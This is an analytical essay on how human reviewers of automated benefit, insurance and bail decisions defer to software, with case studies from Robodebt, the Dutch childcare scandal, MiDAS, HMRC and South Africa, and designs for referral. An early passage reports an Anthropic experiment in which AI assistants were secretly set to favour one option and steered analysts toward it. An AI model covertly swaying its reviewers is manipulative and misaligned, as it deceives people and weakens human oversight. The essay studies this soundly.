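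Forming an opinion first may not stop reviewers from deferring to an AI. In October 2026, UA.News' *Analysts chose the AI’s position in 86% of cases* relayed Al Jazeera's account of an experiment by Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. Fifty professional analysts advised a fictional farmers' cooperative and made four choices, each between two well-argued options. Anthropic had secretly set each analyst's AI assistant to favour one option. The analysts chose that option 86 per cent of the time, when Anthropic would otherwise have expected about half. Analysts who already had a view changed it in 60 per cent of the cases where the assistant disagreed.

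When the analysts explained their choices, 77 per cent used the assistant's arguments, but only 15 per cent named it as the source. A supervisor who read those explanations would probably have taken them for independent judgement. The experiment does not show that the analysts chose badly, because both options were defensible. It also involved only one task, with assistants deliberately set to take sides. It may still be a fair model of hardship decisions, where officials also choose between two defensible positions.

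Workers can resist a software recommendation when they have strong evidence of their own. Hotline staff in Allegheny County, who had already heard the callers' accounts, did so when a computer fault gave them wrong scores. A reviewer who knows the case only through the software has nothing to compare the recommendation with.

### Explanations that persuade

One possible remedy is to give reviewers the reasons for a recommendation. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Narrative AI Advantage* with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social ventures. They asked 72 experts and 156 other volunteers to screen 48 entries to a competition on health equity. The screeners had no help with some entries. For others, they saw a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, either alone or with a written rationale.

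Screeners were 9 percentage points more likely to reject an entry when they had a recommendation from GPT-4. Adding a rationale made no significant difference on objective criteria. On subjective criteria, screeners followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often when it came with a rationale, and experts were as susceptible as everyone else. Lane and colleagues note that GPT-4's rationales are plausible text generated in the same way as the recommendation, so they don't show how the model reached it.

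*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), a later version of the paper, reports that both groups with AI advice made better decisions overall than unaided screeners. The rationale made screeners more likely to follow the advice but did not improve their decisions, and it may have led them to reject more of the promising but unconventional entries.

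According to *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary of the research by the technology firm Okoone, screeners agreed with the recommendation about 75 per cent of the time when they saw it and 54 per cent when they did not. If those figures are right, seeing the recommendation raised agreement by about 21 percentage points. Some of that increase was justified, since decisions improved.

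A claimant's hardship is closer to the subjective criteria than to the objective ones. If a language model wrote a fluent paragraph explaining why the bereaved woman's deposits should count as income, a caseworker might find it most convincing on the question where the caseworker's own judgement matters.

Other experiments suggest that explanations change how often people defer to AI more than they improve accuracy. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that written explanations somewhat increased reliance on AI predictions but had no substantial effect on accuracy. Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes research by De-Arteaga in which participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override a recommendation when the explanation highlighted gender, because they suspected bias. Those overrides were no more accurate than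 others.

An explanation may help more if checking it is easier than doing the task. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes an experiment in which people could either read a passage or check an AI's summary and explanation of it. The two were equally hard, so people accepted the AI's answer. In the funeral case, a reviewer could check a list of the deposits with their reference lines in a minute, much faster than a page of argument about the income rules.

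### Who gets the blame

A reviewer may follow a recommendation because it protects her. The clearest evidence comes from *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025), which studied bail decisions in Kentucky between 2011 and 2013. Judges already had access to a prediction of whether each defendant would miss court or be arrested again. In June 2011 the state added a recommendation not to set money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk, without changing how it calculated risk.

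Albright models a judge who weighs the cost of detaining someone against the cost of releasing someone who then misbehaves. In simplified form, the judge is lenient when

$$p \cdot C_m < C_d$$

Here $p$ is the predicted chance of misconduct, $C_m$ is the cost of misconduct to the judge, and $C_d$ is the cost of detention. If a recommendation only gave judges information about $p$, it should have had no effect, because they already had the prediction. If it shifted part of the blame for misconduct to whoever designed it, $C_m$ would fall and judges should have become more lenient. For example, if $C_m$ falls from 4 times $C_d$ to 2.5 times, the judge will be lenient up to a risk of 40 per cent instead of 25.

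To test this, Albright compared cases that received the new recommendation with high-risk cases that did not, before and after the change. Lenient decisions rose by about 50 per cent in the low- and moderate-risk cases. However, the new policy also required judges to consider the predictions, which she estimated they had previously done in about 80 per cent of cases. After allowing for this, she attributes to the recommendation itself a 30 to 40 per cent rise in lenient decisions in cases near the line between moderate and high risk.

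She also looked at people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors. Any judge could see that these defendants were low risk, so the score added little information. Lenient decisions still rose by about 15 percentage points.

Albright says that her results are consistent with a change in liability. They are stronger evidence against the information theory than for blame in particular, because the judges may also have taken the recommendation as what the state wanted, or followed it to save effort. She cites a similar pattern in US immigration detention, where release rates fell by half after the authorities removed release recommendations, but the cause is less certain there because the predictions changed at the same time.

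In Kentucky, the recommendation protected judges from blame for leniency. Software that recommends refusing a benefit gives caseworkers the same protection when they refuse. A caseworker who follows the recommendation can cite it if the bereaved woman can't pay her rent, but one who overrides it is solely responsible if the claim later proves false.

### Files instead of people

Most of these pressures would affect someone checking invoices as much as someone assessing hardship. Emotional judgement has further problems, the first being that it needs something to respond to.

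Two former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that the claims the system sent for refusal lacked even basic information such as the patient's race and gender. Van Terheyden complained that someone "with no knowledge of me" had second-guessed a clinical decision. With so little information, a compassionate doctor would have had no more reason to hesitate over his claim than a callous one.

Reviewers also often don't see the consequences of decisions. Harvard Business Review's *Cuando los empleados deben rendir cuentas por decisiones generadas por IA* (2026) describes a study that followed loan officers at a large German bank from 2019 to 2025 as they explained decisions made by AI. The officers usually dealt with each customer only briefly, and customers who found a decision confusing or unsatisfactory often left, so the officers learned little from them. Recruiters in the same research answered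 to hiring managers they saw regularly, and they improved how they used the AI's results because the managers kept questioning them.

A caseworker who reviews refusals on a screen is in a weaker position than the loan officers because she may never meet the claimant. If the bereaved woman gives up after the first letter, her file looks the same as the file of someone who accepted that the refusal was right.

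### Compassion at volume

Compassion fatigue is a decline in concern after long exposure to other people's suffering. It plausibly affects reviewers, but nobody seems to have measured it among people who check automated decisions. The case for it rests on related research, such as Scheffer's on the effort that compassion takes and Klimecki's on the distress that empathy can cause. Effort and distress would both give a reviewer who reads about hardship all day good reason to stop paying attention to it.

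A reviewer may also avoid learning why an AI system made its recommendation. In an experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School, participants acted as loan officers and reviewed real applications for $10,000 loans with an AI system's advice. They could ask why the system rated one applicant as riskier than another, which might have revealed that race or gender had affected the rating. Many chose not to ask, and participants were more likely to skip the explanation when their bonuses depended on repayment, according to Harvard Business Review's *Los empleados no están cuestionando lo suficiente los consejos de la IA* (2026).

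The findings suggest that people avoid information that could complicate a decision or cause moral discomfort. The experiment concerned discrimination, not hardship, and the effect of the bonuses shows that money was part of the motive. But a caseworker with 67 seconds per file faces a similar temptation. If she opens the attachment and finds an undertaker's invoice, she must either spend time she doesn't have or knowingly approve a refusal she thinks unjust, and she can avoid both by leaving it closed.

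This would make fatigue hard to distinguish from haste, because both produce quick approvals. They need different responses, since giving reviewers more time per file would not restore concern they have lost.

### What staff learn about mercy

A caseworker's mistake is easier to trace when she wrongly grants a claim than when she wrongly approves a refusal. An auditor can find a wrongful payment and the name of the person who approved it, but the agency usually learns of a wrongful refusal only if the claimant appeals. Cigna estimated that only 5 per cent of patients would appeal a PXDX refusal.

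The caseworker in the earlier example left 120 wrongful refusals in place and wrongly granted 90 claims. If claimants appealed as rarely as Cigna expected its patients to, she would learn of six of the wrongful refusals, while an audit could find all 90 wrongful grants. This feedback would make her look far too generous, even if the wrongful refusals had done more harm, and she would reasonably respond by reversing fewer refusals.

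The bail judges became harsher for a few shifts after one shocking arrest, which suggests that such a lesson could take effect quickly. No comparable event could push them the other way, because nobody finds out whether a detained person would have behaved well.

This can happen without an agency disciplining anyone. A scorecard that counts only cleared cases also penalises caseworkers for showing mercy, because a caseworker who rings the bereaved woman and waits for an invoice clears fewer files that day. Direct evidence from benefits offices would require tracking what happens to staff after they override, which none of these studies did.

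### Humanwashing

An ineffective reviewer can still be useful to the organisation that employs her. *Humanwashing* coins its title by analogy with greenwashing, the practice of making a product sound better for the environment than it is. The paper uses the word for the practice of mentioning a "human in the loop" to make a system seem safe when the human has no evident effect on its decisions.

The researcher Ben Green argues that policies requiring human oversight can be worse than having none. Such policies rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. They then let an agency adopt flawed software and avoid accountability for the harm, because having a reviewer appears to resolve objections to the software. On this view, an agency that openly automated refusals might face harder questions about its error rate than one that paid someone to approve them.

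Neither work measures how reassured the public is. Some indirect support comes from Lind and colleagues, who found that even a hearing held too late to affect the decision makes a procedure seem fairer. A claimant who believes that a person considered her case might also see the process as fairer, and be less inclined to appeal.

An employer may reassure applicants in good faith and still be humanwashing. Most of the employers in the ICO's investigation sincerely regarded their tools as support for a human decision, because a manager was there and had instructions to review everyone. But they could not consistently show what they had done to stop managers relying too heavily on the scores.

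Van Terheyden, a doctor, thought the wording of his letter was suspiciously vague, and he appealed. Another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because he had no previous record of vitamin D deficiency, although such a record would normally have required a test. He then went to an outside reviewer, who read his medical record and found the test justified. Cigna paid the bill more than seven months after his blood test.

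## What went wrong when benefit systems ran without effective human judgement?

Cigna's doctors had the authority to open a file and approve the claim. In several public benefit systems, either nobody looked at the case before the refusal or demand went out, or officials looked but believed they had to follow the rule. Inquiries, audits and lawsuits have documented much of what happened, so we can ask in each case whether a more compassionate official would have helped.

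### Robodebt: earnings spread over a year

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, was designed to find people who had been overpaid welfare. The benefits agency, Centrelink, calculated each fortnight's payment from what a person had earned in that fortnight, but the tax office usually knew only their earnings for the year. If the two sets of records disagreed and the person did not explain why, the software treated the annual earnings as if the person had earned the same amount every fortnight.

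The error is easy to reproduce with invented figures. A man without work receives A$600 a fortnight for 13 fortnights. He then finds a job, stops claiming and earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the other half of the year. The benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$100 a fortnight. The software would calculate his debt as

$$D = n \cdot \left(P - b\!\left(\tfrac{Y}{26}\right)\right)$$

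Here $n$ is the number of fortnights he claimed, $P$ is what he received each time, $Y$ is his annual earnings and $b$ is the benefit due at a given income. His A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, for which the benefit is A$150. The software therefore bills him for 13 times A$450, or A$5,850, when he owes nothing. The calculation is correct for someone with steady earnings, but many people who claim benefits have irregular work.

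Before Robodebt, staff who found a mismatch usually asked the employer or the claimant for payslips. The scheme left that work to claimants, who had to account online for wages earned years earlier. The Federal Court later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

Members of an appeals tribunal began setting debts aside in 2017, because average earnings are not evidence of what someone earned in a particular fortnight. The agency did not challenge those rulings in a higher court and kept averaging other people's earnings. It stopped only in November 2019, when the government conceded a case that Deanna Amato had brought in the Federal Court. A Royal Commission reported in 2023 that government lawyers had warned, before the scheme began, that averaging would probably need new legislation.

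Officials could have seen what was wrong with these debts by checking a payslip, even if they felt no compassion. Compassion might have led them to ask for the payslip. But if they had only waived the debts of people who moved them, the unlawful method would have stayed in place for everyone else.

### The Dutch scandal: officials without room for mercy

In the Netherlands, people did examine the cases. The tax authority paid parents a childcare allowance in advance, and parents paid the remaining costs. If a parent could not prove that she had paid her full share, the authority reclaimed the whole year's allowance.

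For example, a parent has childcare costs of €10,000 and receives an allowance of €8,000, but can prove that she paid only €9,000 to the nursery. Reducing her allowance proportionately, by a tenth, would mean she had to repay €800, but the authority's rule required her to repay all €8,000.

Officials considered parents' objections and judges heard their appeals, but for years the Council of State, the highest administrative court, agreed that the statute allowed only full repayment or none. In October 2019 it reversed its position and accepted proportionate repayment, although parliament had not changed the wording. The all-or-nothing rule had been an interpretation, which the court could have softened earlier instead of telling officials and lower courts that it was fixed.

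The authority also treated many of these parents as suspected fraudsters, and its software gave higher risk scores to applicants without Dutch nationality. Tens of thousands of parents suffered financially. A few lawyers, the national ombudsman, journalists and members of parliament exposed the affair, and the government resigned over it in January 2021.

Many Dutch scholars responded by calling for more individual, humane treatment. In *The Invisible Citizen in the Digital State*, Ranchordás (2024) again objects to making exceptions routinely and would rather redesign digital government around citizens' rights.

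The scandal partly supports her view. The parents needed a proportionate rule that applied to all of them, which the court eventually provided. Kind officials would have helped only the families whose files they handled. But the court took years to change course, and in that time even uneven mercy would have saved some families from ruin.

### MiDAS: fraud without evidence of intent

In 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, which compared claims with employers' records and treated discrepancies as possible fraud. Claimants received a questionnaire, often in an online account they no longer used, and the software could record a finding of fraud if they did not answer within days. The penalty was up to four times the disputed money, on top of repayment.

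The Contrarian's *The Algorithm Said No*, an opinion piece, reports that an audit found 93 per cent of the system's flags wrong and that the state paid $20 million. The 93 per cent comes from the agency's first review, which covered about 22,000 fraud findings made by the software alone. A later, larger count put the error rate at 85 per cent for findings made without human involvement and 44 per cent for those in which staff played some part.

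Staff may have handled different kinds of cases, so the gap between 85 and 44 per cent does not measure how much they helped. But involving staff was not enough, since nearly half of their fraud accusations were also wrong.

Fraud requires an intention to deceive, and a discrepancy between two records can't establish that. An employer might have entered the wrong week, or a claimant might have misunderstood a question. A caseworker could have learned the cause by ringing the claimant. Even without a call, the agency could have avoided most of the false findings by not treating silence as proof of guilt. The Contrarian points out that it took lawsuits to expose the problem, after people had already paid.

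### Child benefit and the flights nobody took

The British child benefit suspensions involved staff from the start. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, pays the benefit to about 6.9 million families and relies on them to say if they move abroad. In 2025 it began using Home Office travel data to look for claimants who had left the country and apparently not returned. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries between August and October and suspended each family's payments immediately.

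The data came mainly from passenger details that airlines send before departure, so they included people who had never boarded. The Detail's *'Disastrous' anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* mentions one such family, whose child had a seizure at the departure gate. The data also covered only flights, so a family that flew out of Belfast, flew back to Dublin and drove home across the border appeared to have emigrated. The Home Office had advised HMRC that it could use the records to start an enquiry but not to determine where someone lived.

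HMRC told the auditors that it had not used automated decision-making, because staff suspended the payments manually. But those staff no longer made a check that would have revealed many of the mistakes. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff had first searched payroll records for signs that the claimant still had a job in the UK, which removed 12 per cent of the matches before anyone lost a payment. HMRC had to use temporary workers for the full scheme. It thought they lacked the judgement needed to read the payroll records, so it moved the check to the end of the process.

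Other changes made matters worse. The search now went back five years instead of one, and HMRC did not notice this until the scheme was under way. People who had travelled to most European countries received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. HMRC had not tested the longer form or asked its own customer specialists about it. It had expected only a small administrative burden for eligible families.

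### How many families did HMRC get wrong?

HMRC mistakenly suspended Child Benefit for about 14,400 eligible claimants, or about three in five of the 23,794 whose payments it stopped. HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks, gave this count in a September letter to parliament's Treasury Committee, which also listed about 9,300 ineligible claimants and about 100 open cases (Marks, 2026). Reports often give the number of wrongly affected parents as 17,048, a figure HMRC has since revised. *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* (Dunton, 2026) reports that Marks gave MPs that figure in January 2026 as the number of claimants whose payments had resumed by the end of December.

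Both numbers are approximate. After the complaints began, HMRC let people confirm by telephone, without documents, that they lived in the UK. The National Audit Office thinks this probably made it easier for claimants to pass, so a few of the 14,400 may not have been eligible.

The 9,300 may also include people wrongly classed as ineligible, because HMRC also stops payments to people who do not reply. Dunton reported 5,600 cases in January in which people had not responded and HMRC presumed they had left the country. The number HMRC had classed as ineligible then rose from about 1,000 at the end of December to 9,600 by the end of February. Marks's letter does not say how many of them never answered. Some may have been parents who lived at the address on the letter and were too frightened or confused to deal with it. The Detail reported that claimants in the pilot later overturned about 14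 per cent of the findings against them.

HMRC investigated 826 people in Northern Ireland, of whom 744 (90 per cent) were eligible. A local caseworker might have recognised the problem with Dublin airport from a single file. The pilot had started from a sample of 200,000 claimants across the UK, but a senior HMRC official told MPs that it had probably examined only about 140 cases in Northern Ireland, which he thought might have been too few to reveal the problem.

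HMRC noticed the problem in mid-October, as calls from claimants increased and The Detail and the Guardian reported on the suspensions. It brought back a simpler payroll check, which restored 5,327 payments by mid-November. By February it had handled more than 22,500 calls about the scheme, almost one for every enquiry. Calling each family before stopping its payments might therefore have cost HMRC little more than answering calls afterwards.

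When HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026, it restored the early payroll check and gave families a month to respond before any suspension. Almost half of the first 650 or so cases to close were ineligible, compared with 39 per cent in the first rollout. The final share may be higher, because eligible people tend to settle their cases sooner. In the first rollout, only 8 per cent of the cases that had closed by December 2025 were ineligible.

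### South Africa: any deposit may count

Writing in the Daily Maverick, a South African news site, the lawyers Busisiwe Kamolane-Kgadima and Blossom Matizirofa describe a scenario very like the bereaved woman's situation. Someone's aunt dies, relatives send money for the funeral, and the state refuses the bereaved person a grant because of the deposits. The lawyers do not present this as an actual applicant's case, but they think many people have had similar refusals. Their employer represented an organisation that joined the litigation over this grant to advise the court.

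The Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month to adults under 60 whose income is no more than R624. According to the High Court judgment in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025), the South African Social Security Agency applied this test by checking government databases and asking banks how much money had entered the applicant's account. The government interpreted "income" and "financial support" to include one-off gifts and money from relatives.

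A person refused in this way could appeal to a tribunal, but the regulations barred appellants from submitting anything they had not provided with the application. The bereaved woman could not have shown the tribunal her undertaker's invoice, so even the most sympathetic member would have had only the bank's figure to go on. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that, according to the campaigners who brought the case, the tribunal rejected 99 per cent of appeals. A high rejection rate would be expected when appellants can't introduce new facts.

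The number of people wrongly refused is uncertain. When the government tightened the rules in April 2022, approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. Much of that fall must have come from a lower income limit, which the government later raised. The campaigners relied on a 2021 estimate by university researchers that the state was wrongly rejecting 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people, largely because its employment data were one to two years old. That estimate predates the present rules.

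The National Treasury defended the bank check as the most reliable evidence of a person's means and said a grant this large needed protection against fraud. It accepted that appeals should admit new evidence and argued that this would correct mistaken refusals. It warned that ignoring gifts and loans altogether could raise the cost by up to R60 billion a year.

At R370 a month, R60 billion would pay for about 13.5 million more grants. About nine million people are now approved, so the total would exceed the 18.3 million people the government estimates are poor enough to qualify. The Treasury's figure is therefore probably too high. But even a fraction of it would mean that money from relatives affects millions of claims, so the rule itself should address that money rather than leaving it to exceptions.

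In January 2025 Twala agreed that the state needs safeguards but held that they must be reasonable and must not serve to exclude people entitled to the grant. Daily Maverick's *SRD grant system design has 'ulterior purpose' to exclude people* (2026) reports that he found the online-only application irrational and said its ulterior purpose was to reduce how many people received the grant. He also found the bank verification and the flawed database checks unlawful. According to Business Day's *Treasury's austerity resolve put to test after SRD court ruling* (2025), the judgment set aside the government's interpretation of income and financial support. The judgment also required the government to let people present new evidence on appeal, according to the law firm summary *Breaking barriers* (Fasken, 2025).

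The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. Bizcommunity's *Sassa's R370-a-month grant has its day in the Supreme Court of Appeal* reports that the court reserved judgment. No ruling appears to have followed by early October. Meanwhile, Sowetan's *Why government is challenging ruling on 'exclusionary' SRD grant* (2026) notes that the High Court's orders have not led to changes in the system.

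### Two current promises of a human decision

Agencies now often announce in advance that a person will decide. Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older and disabled people, started a scheme called WISeR in January 2026. It uses AI to screen certain treatments that doctors order in six states, either before the patient receives them or before Medicare pays. Medicare's administrators have promised that licensed clinicians, not machines, will make the final decision on any refusal.

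Cigna also had licensed doctors sign its refusals, so the promise means little unless we know how long the clinicians spend on each request and what they read. The Contrarian objects that Medicare pays WISeR's contractors from the savings that refusals produce. A wrongful refusal saves as much as a correct one unless the patient or doctor contests it, so a contractor has a financial reason not to look too hard for mistakes. The article gives no error rate for WISeR, and its case against the scheme rests on the incentive and the record of earlier systems.

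Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing a machine learning model that selects Universal Credit claims for review. Universal Credit is the main means-tested benefit for people of working age. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports a spokesperson's promise that a member of staff will always make the decision on a selected case. The department says reviews of this kind have already saved £1.7 billion.

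The promise covers the outcome of a review but not the selection of people for it, and selection can do harm even if every later decision is correct. Suppose two groups each have 10,000 claimants, 1,000 of them with incorrect claims. If the model selects 20 per cent of one group and 10 per cent of the other, and does no better than chance within each group, staff will find about 200 errors in the first group and 100 in the second. They will also review about 1,800 people with correct claims in the first group and 900 in the second. A fair and kind reviewer could close all those cases correctly and never notice the difference, because she sees only the people the model selects. If the department then trained the model on these results without allowing for how the cases were chosen, the first group would look riskier.

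The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, says earlier DWP tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and claimants from outside the UK. It also found that only 21 per cent of reviews identify a payment error. That figure covers reviews in general, and the new model may do better. Claimants will find it hard to tell, because the department keeps some of the selection criteria secret to protect against fraud.

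### What a compassionate reviewer could have changed

Of these failures, caseworkers could most easily have prevented the child benefit suspensions and the MiDAS findings. The rules already allowed the right result, and a telephone call or a payroll search could have supplied the missing facts. A caseworker who worried about what a family would live on had good reason to check before stopping the money. But she would have needed time and training to do so, and HMRC had given the work to people it considered unable to make the check.

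The government needed to change Robodebt's method, and it had no lawful basis for the debts until it did. In the Dutch case, helping the parents required a different reading of the statute. A compassionate official in either system could have spared some people if her superiors had let her, but she would have been treating them better than others with the same claim to relief.

South Africa needed to change what its tribunal could consider, how it defined income and how people applied. If the tribunal could read an invoice, a sympathetic member could help the bereaved woman. But in March 2023 about 14 million people applied for the grant and the agency approved 8.3 million. A ten-minute phone call to each of the other 5.7 million would have taken 950,000 hours. Excluding funeral gifts from the definition of income would help everyone in the woman's position much sooner. Reviewers also could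 not help people who never applied because they had no smartphone.

Even a successful review can come too late. The Contrarian describes the case of Omega Young, a cancer patient in Indiana whose benefits an automated system cut off because she missed an appointment while in hospital. She won her appeal the day after she died. Continuing payments until someone has heard the claimant's answer would protect people in her position even if the reviewer is slow or indifferent.

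Some officials did care and raised concerns. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the Dutch tax authority, wrote a memo advising it to compensate a group of parents whose allowance it had wrongly stopped. That same year Colleen Taylor, who worked on Robodebt cases, wrote to the head of her department that the scheme was charging people money they did not owe. The Dutch authority set Palmen's advice aside, and Robodebt continued for more than two years after Taylor's warning.

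## Where in the process should a person decide?

Sandra Palmen and Colleen Taylor both saw that their agencies were treating people wrongly, but neither was in a position to stop it. An agency that wants its staff to correct such failures must choose which cases they see, when they see them and what they may change. There are seven main designs for this kind of review, and most agencies will need more than one.

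### Sign-off on every case

The software prepares each case and recommends a result. A caseworker compares the recommendation with the file, asks for anything that is missing, and then approves or changes the result. She must sign every payment or refusal before it takes effect.

The information that software shows a caseworker can affect her decision. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes four arrangements that Albright distinguishes. An official may see nothing from the algorithm, see its prediction, see a prediction with a recommendation, or have no say because the algorithm's rule settles the case. Judges in Kentucky already saw predictions but had released only 32 per cent of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. Adding a recommendation made the judges more lenient. An agency that wants a caseworker's own view could therefore show her the facts, and perhaps a score,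 but no recommendation.

Sign-off suits decisions that are few and serious, such as taking a child into care or holding someone in jail. McKay describes the case of Keith White, who spent 83 days in jail before his trial because he could not pay the $7,500 bail a Kentucky judge set in 2018. An hour of a judge's time is little compared with 83 days in jail, but the bail judges Angelova studied decided every case themselves and still decided many of them badly.

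Having a caseworker review every claim works poorly in a benefits office with thousands of routine claims. Most files need no change, so she soon expects to approve the next one, and checking obvious approvals leaves her less time for doubtful refusals.

### Software that may grant but not refuse

Under grant-only automation, the software may approve an application on its own, but only a person may refuse one. If the software finds that an application meets the conditions for approval, the claimant gets her benefit at once. If not, a caseworker decides the application from the beginning.

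Letting software approve cases on its own while staff review the refusals makes sense where a wrongful refusal does more harm than a wrongful grant, because staff can use the time saved on approvals to examine refusals. It is riskier where a wrongful grant is hard to undo. Nobody checks the approvals, so a fraudster who learns what the software accepts can use the same trick many times.

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) uses a cautious version for visitor visas and for applications from spouses and partners. According to IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the minister, none of its systems can refuse an application or recommend that an officer refuse it. The software approves only the eligibility part of straightforward applications. For visitors already in Canada, an officer then checks whether the applicant is still admissible and makes the final decision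 (IRCC notice, 2022).

IRCC also teaches its officers that the lack of an automatic approval is not a reason to refuse. Suppose the software correctly approves 8,000 of 10,000 applications, and 200 of the other 2,000 also deserve approval. An officer who once approved 82 per cent of her files should now approve 10 per cent. After a few months, she may forget her training and begin to assume that each new file should be refused.

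Immigration lawyers interviewed for New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* think the sorting already influences officers. Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed cites internal figures suggesting that officers spend under two minutes on each temporary resident application. She argues that they look for reasons to refuse once the system flags a file as high risk. Her evidence is limited, since she has seen such flags in officers' notes only a handful of times among thousands of cases. The department says that its tools do not make or alter decisions, but this seems inconsistent with its own account of automatic eligibility approvals.

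An applicant can ask for reconsideration of a refusal or take it to court, but another lawyer, Yameena Ansari, told New Canadian Media that there is no formal way to challenge the sorting. The records that applicants can obtain don't show whether the sorting affected the decision.

Delays can also harm applicants, even those who are never refused. New Canadian Media describes a University of Toronto study that compared the department's assessment of its visa sorting system with thousands of Reddit posts by applicants. The posts described delays that disrupted weddings, pregnancies and job offers, effects the department had rated as moderate and reversible at most. People who post about their visas are probably unhappier than other applicants, so the study can't show how common these delays are. But a benefits claimant whose file waits in a queue for three months gets no money during that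 time. A grant-only design therefore needs a deadline, after which the agency pays provisionally until a caseworker has read the file.

For a benefit already being paid, the equivalent rule is that software may continue payments but only a person may stop them. HMRC formally met that rule when its staff suspended child benefit by hand, but they no longer checked payroll records first.

### Referral of uncertain or sensitive cases

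With referral, the software decides most cases, including refusals, and hands a case to a person when the case meets a stated test. The test may be that the software's confidence is low, or that the case involves a sensitive fact such as a recent death or a child in the household. Referral suits an agency with many similar cases and a minority that call for special knowledge.

Researchers who study *learning to defer* try to work out which cases the software should hand over. Their answer, in general form, is to send case $x$ to a person when

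$$L_{\text{machine}}(x) > L_{\text{person}}(x) + c$$

$L$ is the expected loss, which is the chance of each mistake multiplied by the harm it does, and $c$ is the cost of the review. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove a simpler version in which all mistakes are equally bad and review is free. The software should then hand over a case whenever its best answer is no more likely to be right than the person's:

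$$\max_y P(Y = y \mid x) \le P(M = Y \mid x)$$

Here $Y$ is the correct answer and $M$ is the person's decision. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) assigns a loss of $\beta$ to every case handed to an expert, plus $\alpha$ if the expert is wrong. In a benefits office, $\alpha$ would be the harm of a caseworker's mistake and $\beta$ the cost of her time.

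Suppose a wrongful refusal does 3 units of harm, a wrongful grant does 1, and a review costs 0.1. The software proposes a refusal that has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, so the expected loss from letting it stand is 0.1 × 3, or 0.3. A caseworker who reverses 40 per cent of wrongful refusals and 5 per cent of correct ones has an expected loss of

$$0.1 \times 0.6 \times 3 + 0.9 \times 0.05 \times 1 = 0.225$$

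The total, including the cost of her time, is 0.325, so the agency does slightly better without the review. If she has time to ring claimants and catches 80 per cent of wrongful refusals, her expected loss falls to 0.105 and the total to 0.205. The case should then go to her because her review is more accurate, even though the software is exactly as likely to be wrong as before.

An older method, which Mozannar and Sontag trace back to 1970, ignores how well the reviewer would judge each case. It assigns every referral the same fixed penalty, so the software decides any case in which its confidence is above a set level. A caseworker would get the files where the software's confidence is low, even if she finds them just as hard, and would not see high-confidence files in which she would easily spot a mistake.

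### Why a confident program can miss hardship

The program that refused the bereaved woman benefit rated its calculation as certain, but the refusal did harm because she had already passed the money to an undertaker. If the agency estimates expected loss from the program's confidence, it will get a figure near zero and never refer her case to a person.

Mozannar and Sontag allow for a person who has information the software lacks, and they describe the hard part as deciding when to hand over a case without that information. Their method learns from past cases and needs the facts the software had, the expert's decision and the correct answer for each one. If caseworkers had often found that a funeral explained a burst of small deposits, the software could learn to refer cases with that pattern to a person, however certain its calculations were.

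Which cases the software learns to refer to a person depends on who supplies the correct answers. If the agency produces them by applying its income rule to old files, the software is right by definition and will learn never to refer a case. It can learn about hardship only if someone has investigated a good number of the refusals it made with high confidence and recorded what the just decision would have been.

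Mozannar and Sontag also show why an agency should build the decision software and the referral test together, instead of adding the test later. In their example, there are two groups of cases, and a simple program can separate right answers from wrong ones only with a straight line. The expert handles the larger group perfectly. A program trained alone has to fit both groups and does badly on each. If the designers train it together with the referral test, it can leave the larger group to the expert and concentrate on the smaller one. In a benefits office, the software might become very good at assessing ordinary wages and leave irregular gifts to caseworkers.

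Mozannar and Sontag tested their method on photographs, offensive language and chest X-rays, with simulated experts for the X-rays. The question of whether an X-ray shows pneumonia has a definite answer, even if doctors disagree. But caseworkers may disagree about hardship because they hold different values, and the method would then learn the values of whoever supplied the answers.

Later work extends the choice to several experts. In *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), each expert may be a person or another model, and the software picks one by weighing accuracy against cost. An agency could use this to send cases involving foreign earnings to one specialist and cases involving bereavement to another. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) points out that most research assumes the information about experts is already available, although collecting it costs money. The expense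 may discourage an agency from investigating confident refusals, the cases it most needs to learn about.

Until it has such data, an agency can list sensitive facts that always trigger a referral. This method is crude, but it does not rely on the software's confidence estimates. It works only for facts in the agency's records. An applicant's file may not record her father's death, for example, if he lived elsewhere and claimed nothing. Asking every applicant whether someone close to them has died recently would fill that gap and cost less than better software.

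### Review on request

The cheapest way to involve a person is to wait until a claimant asks for a review. The software decides, the agency sends a letter, and a caseworker reopens the case if the claimant objects. The claimant can then supply facts that neither the software nor the caseworker had. This suits claimants who understand the letter well enough to spot a mistake, and decisions that do little harm while they wait, such as a small correction to next month's payment.

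To compare the options, suppose an agency receives 10,000 applications and the software proposes to refuse 2,000 of them, 200 wrongly. A proper review takes 20 minutes. One in ten refused claimants asks for a review, whether or not the refusal was wrong. The middle row of the table shows grant-only automation.

| Design | Cases a person sees | Hours needed | Wrongful refusals that reach a person |
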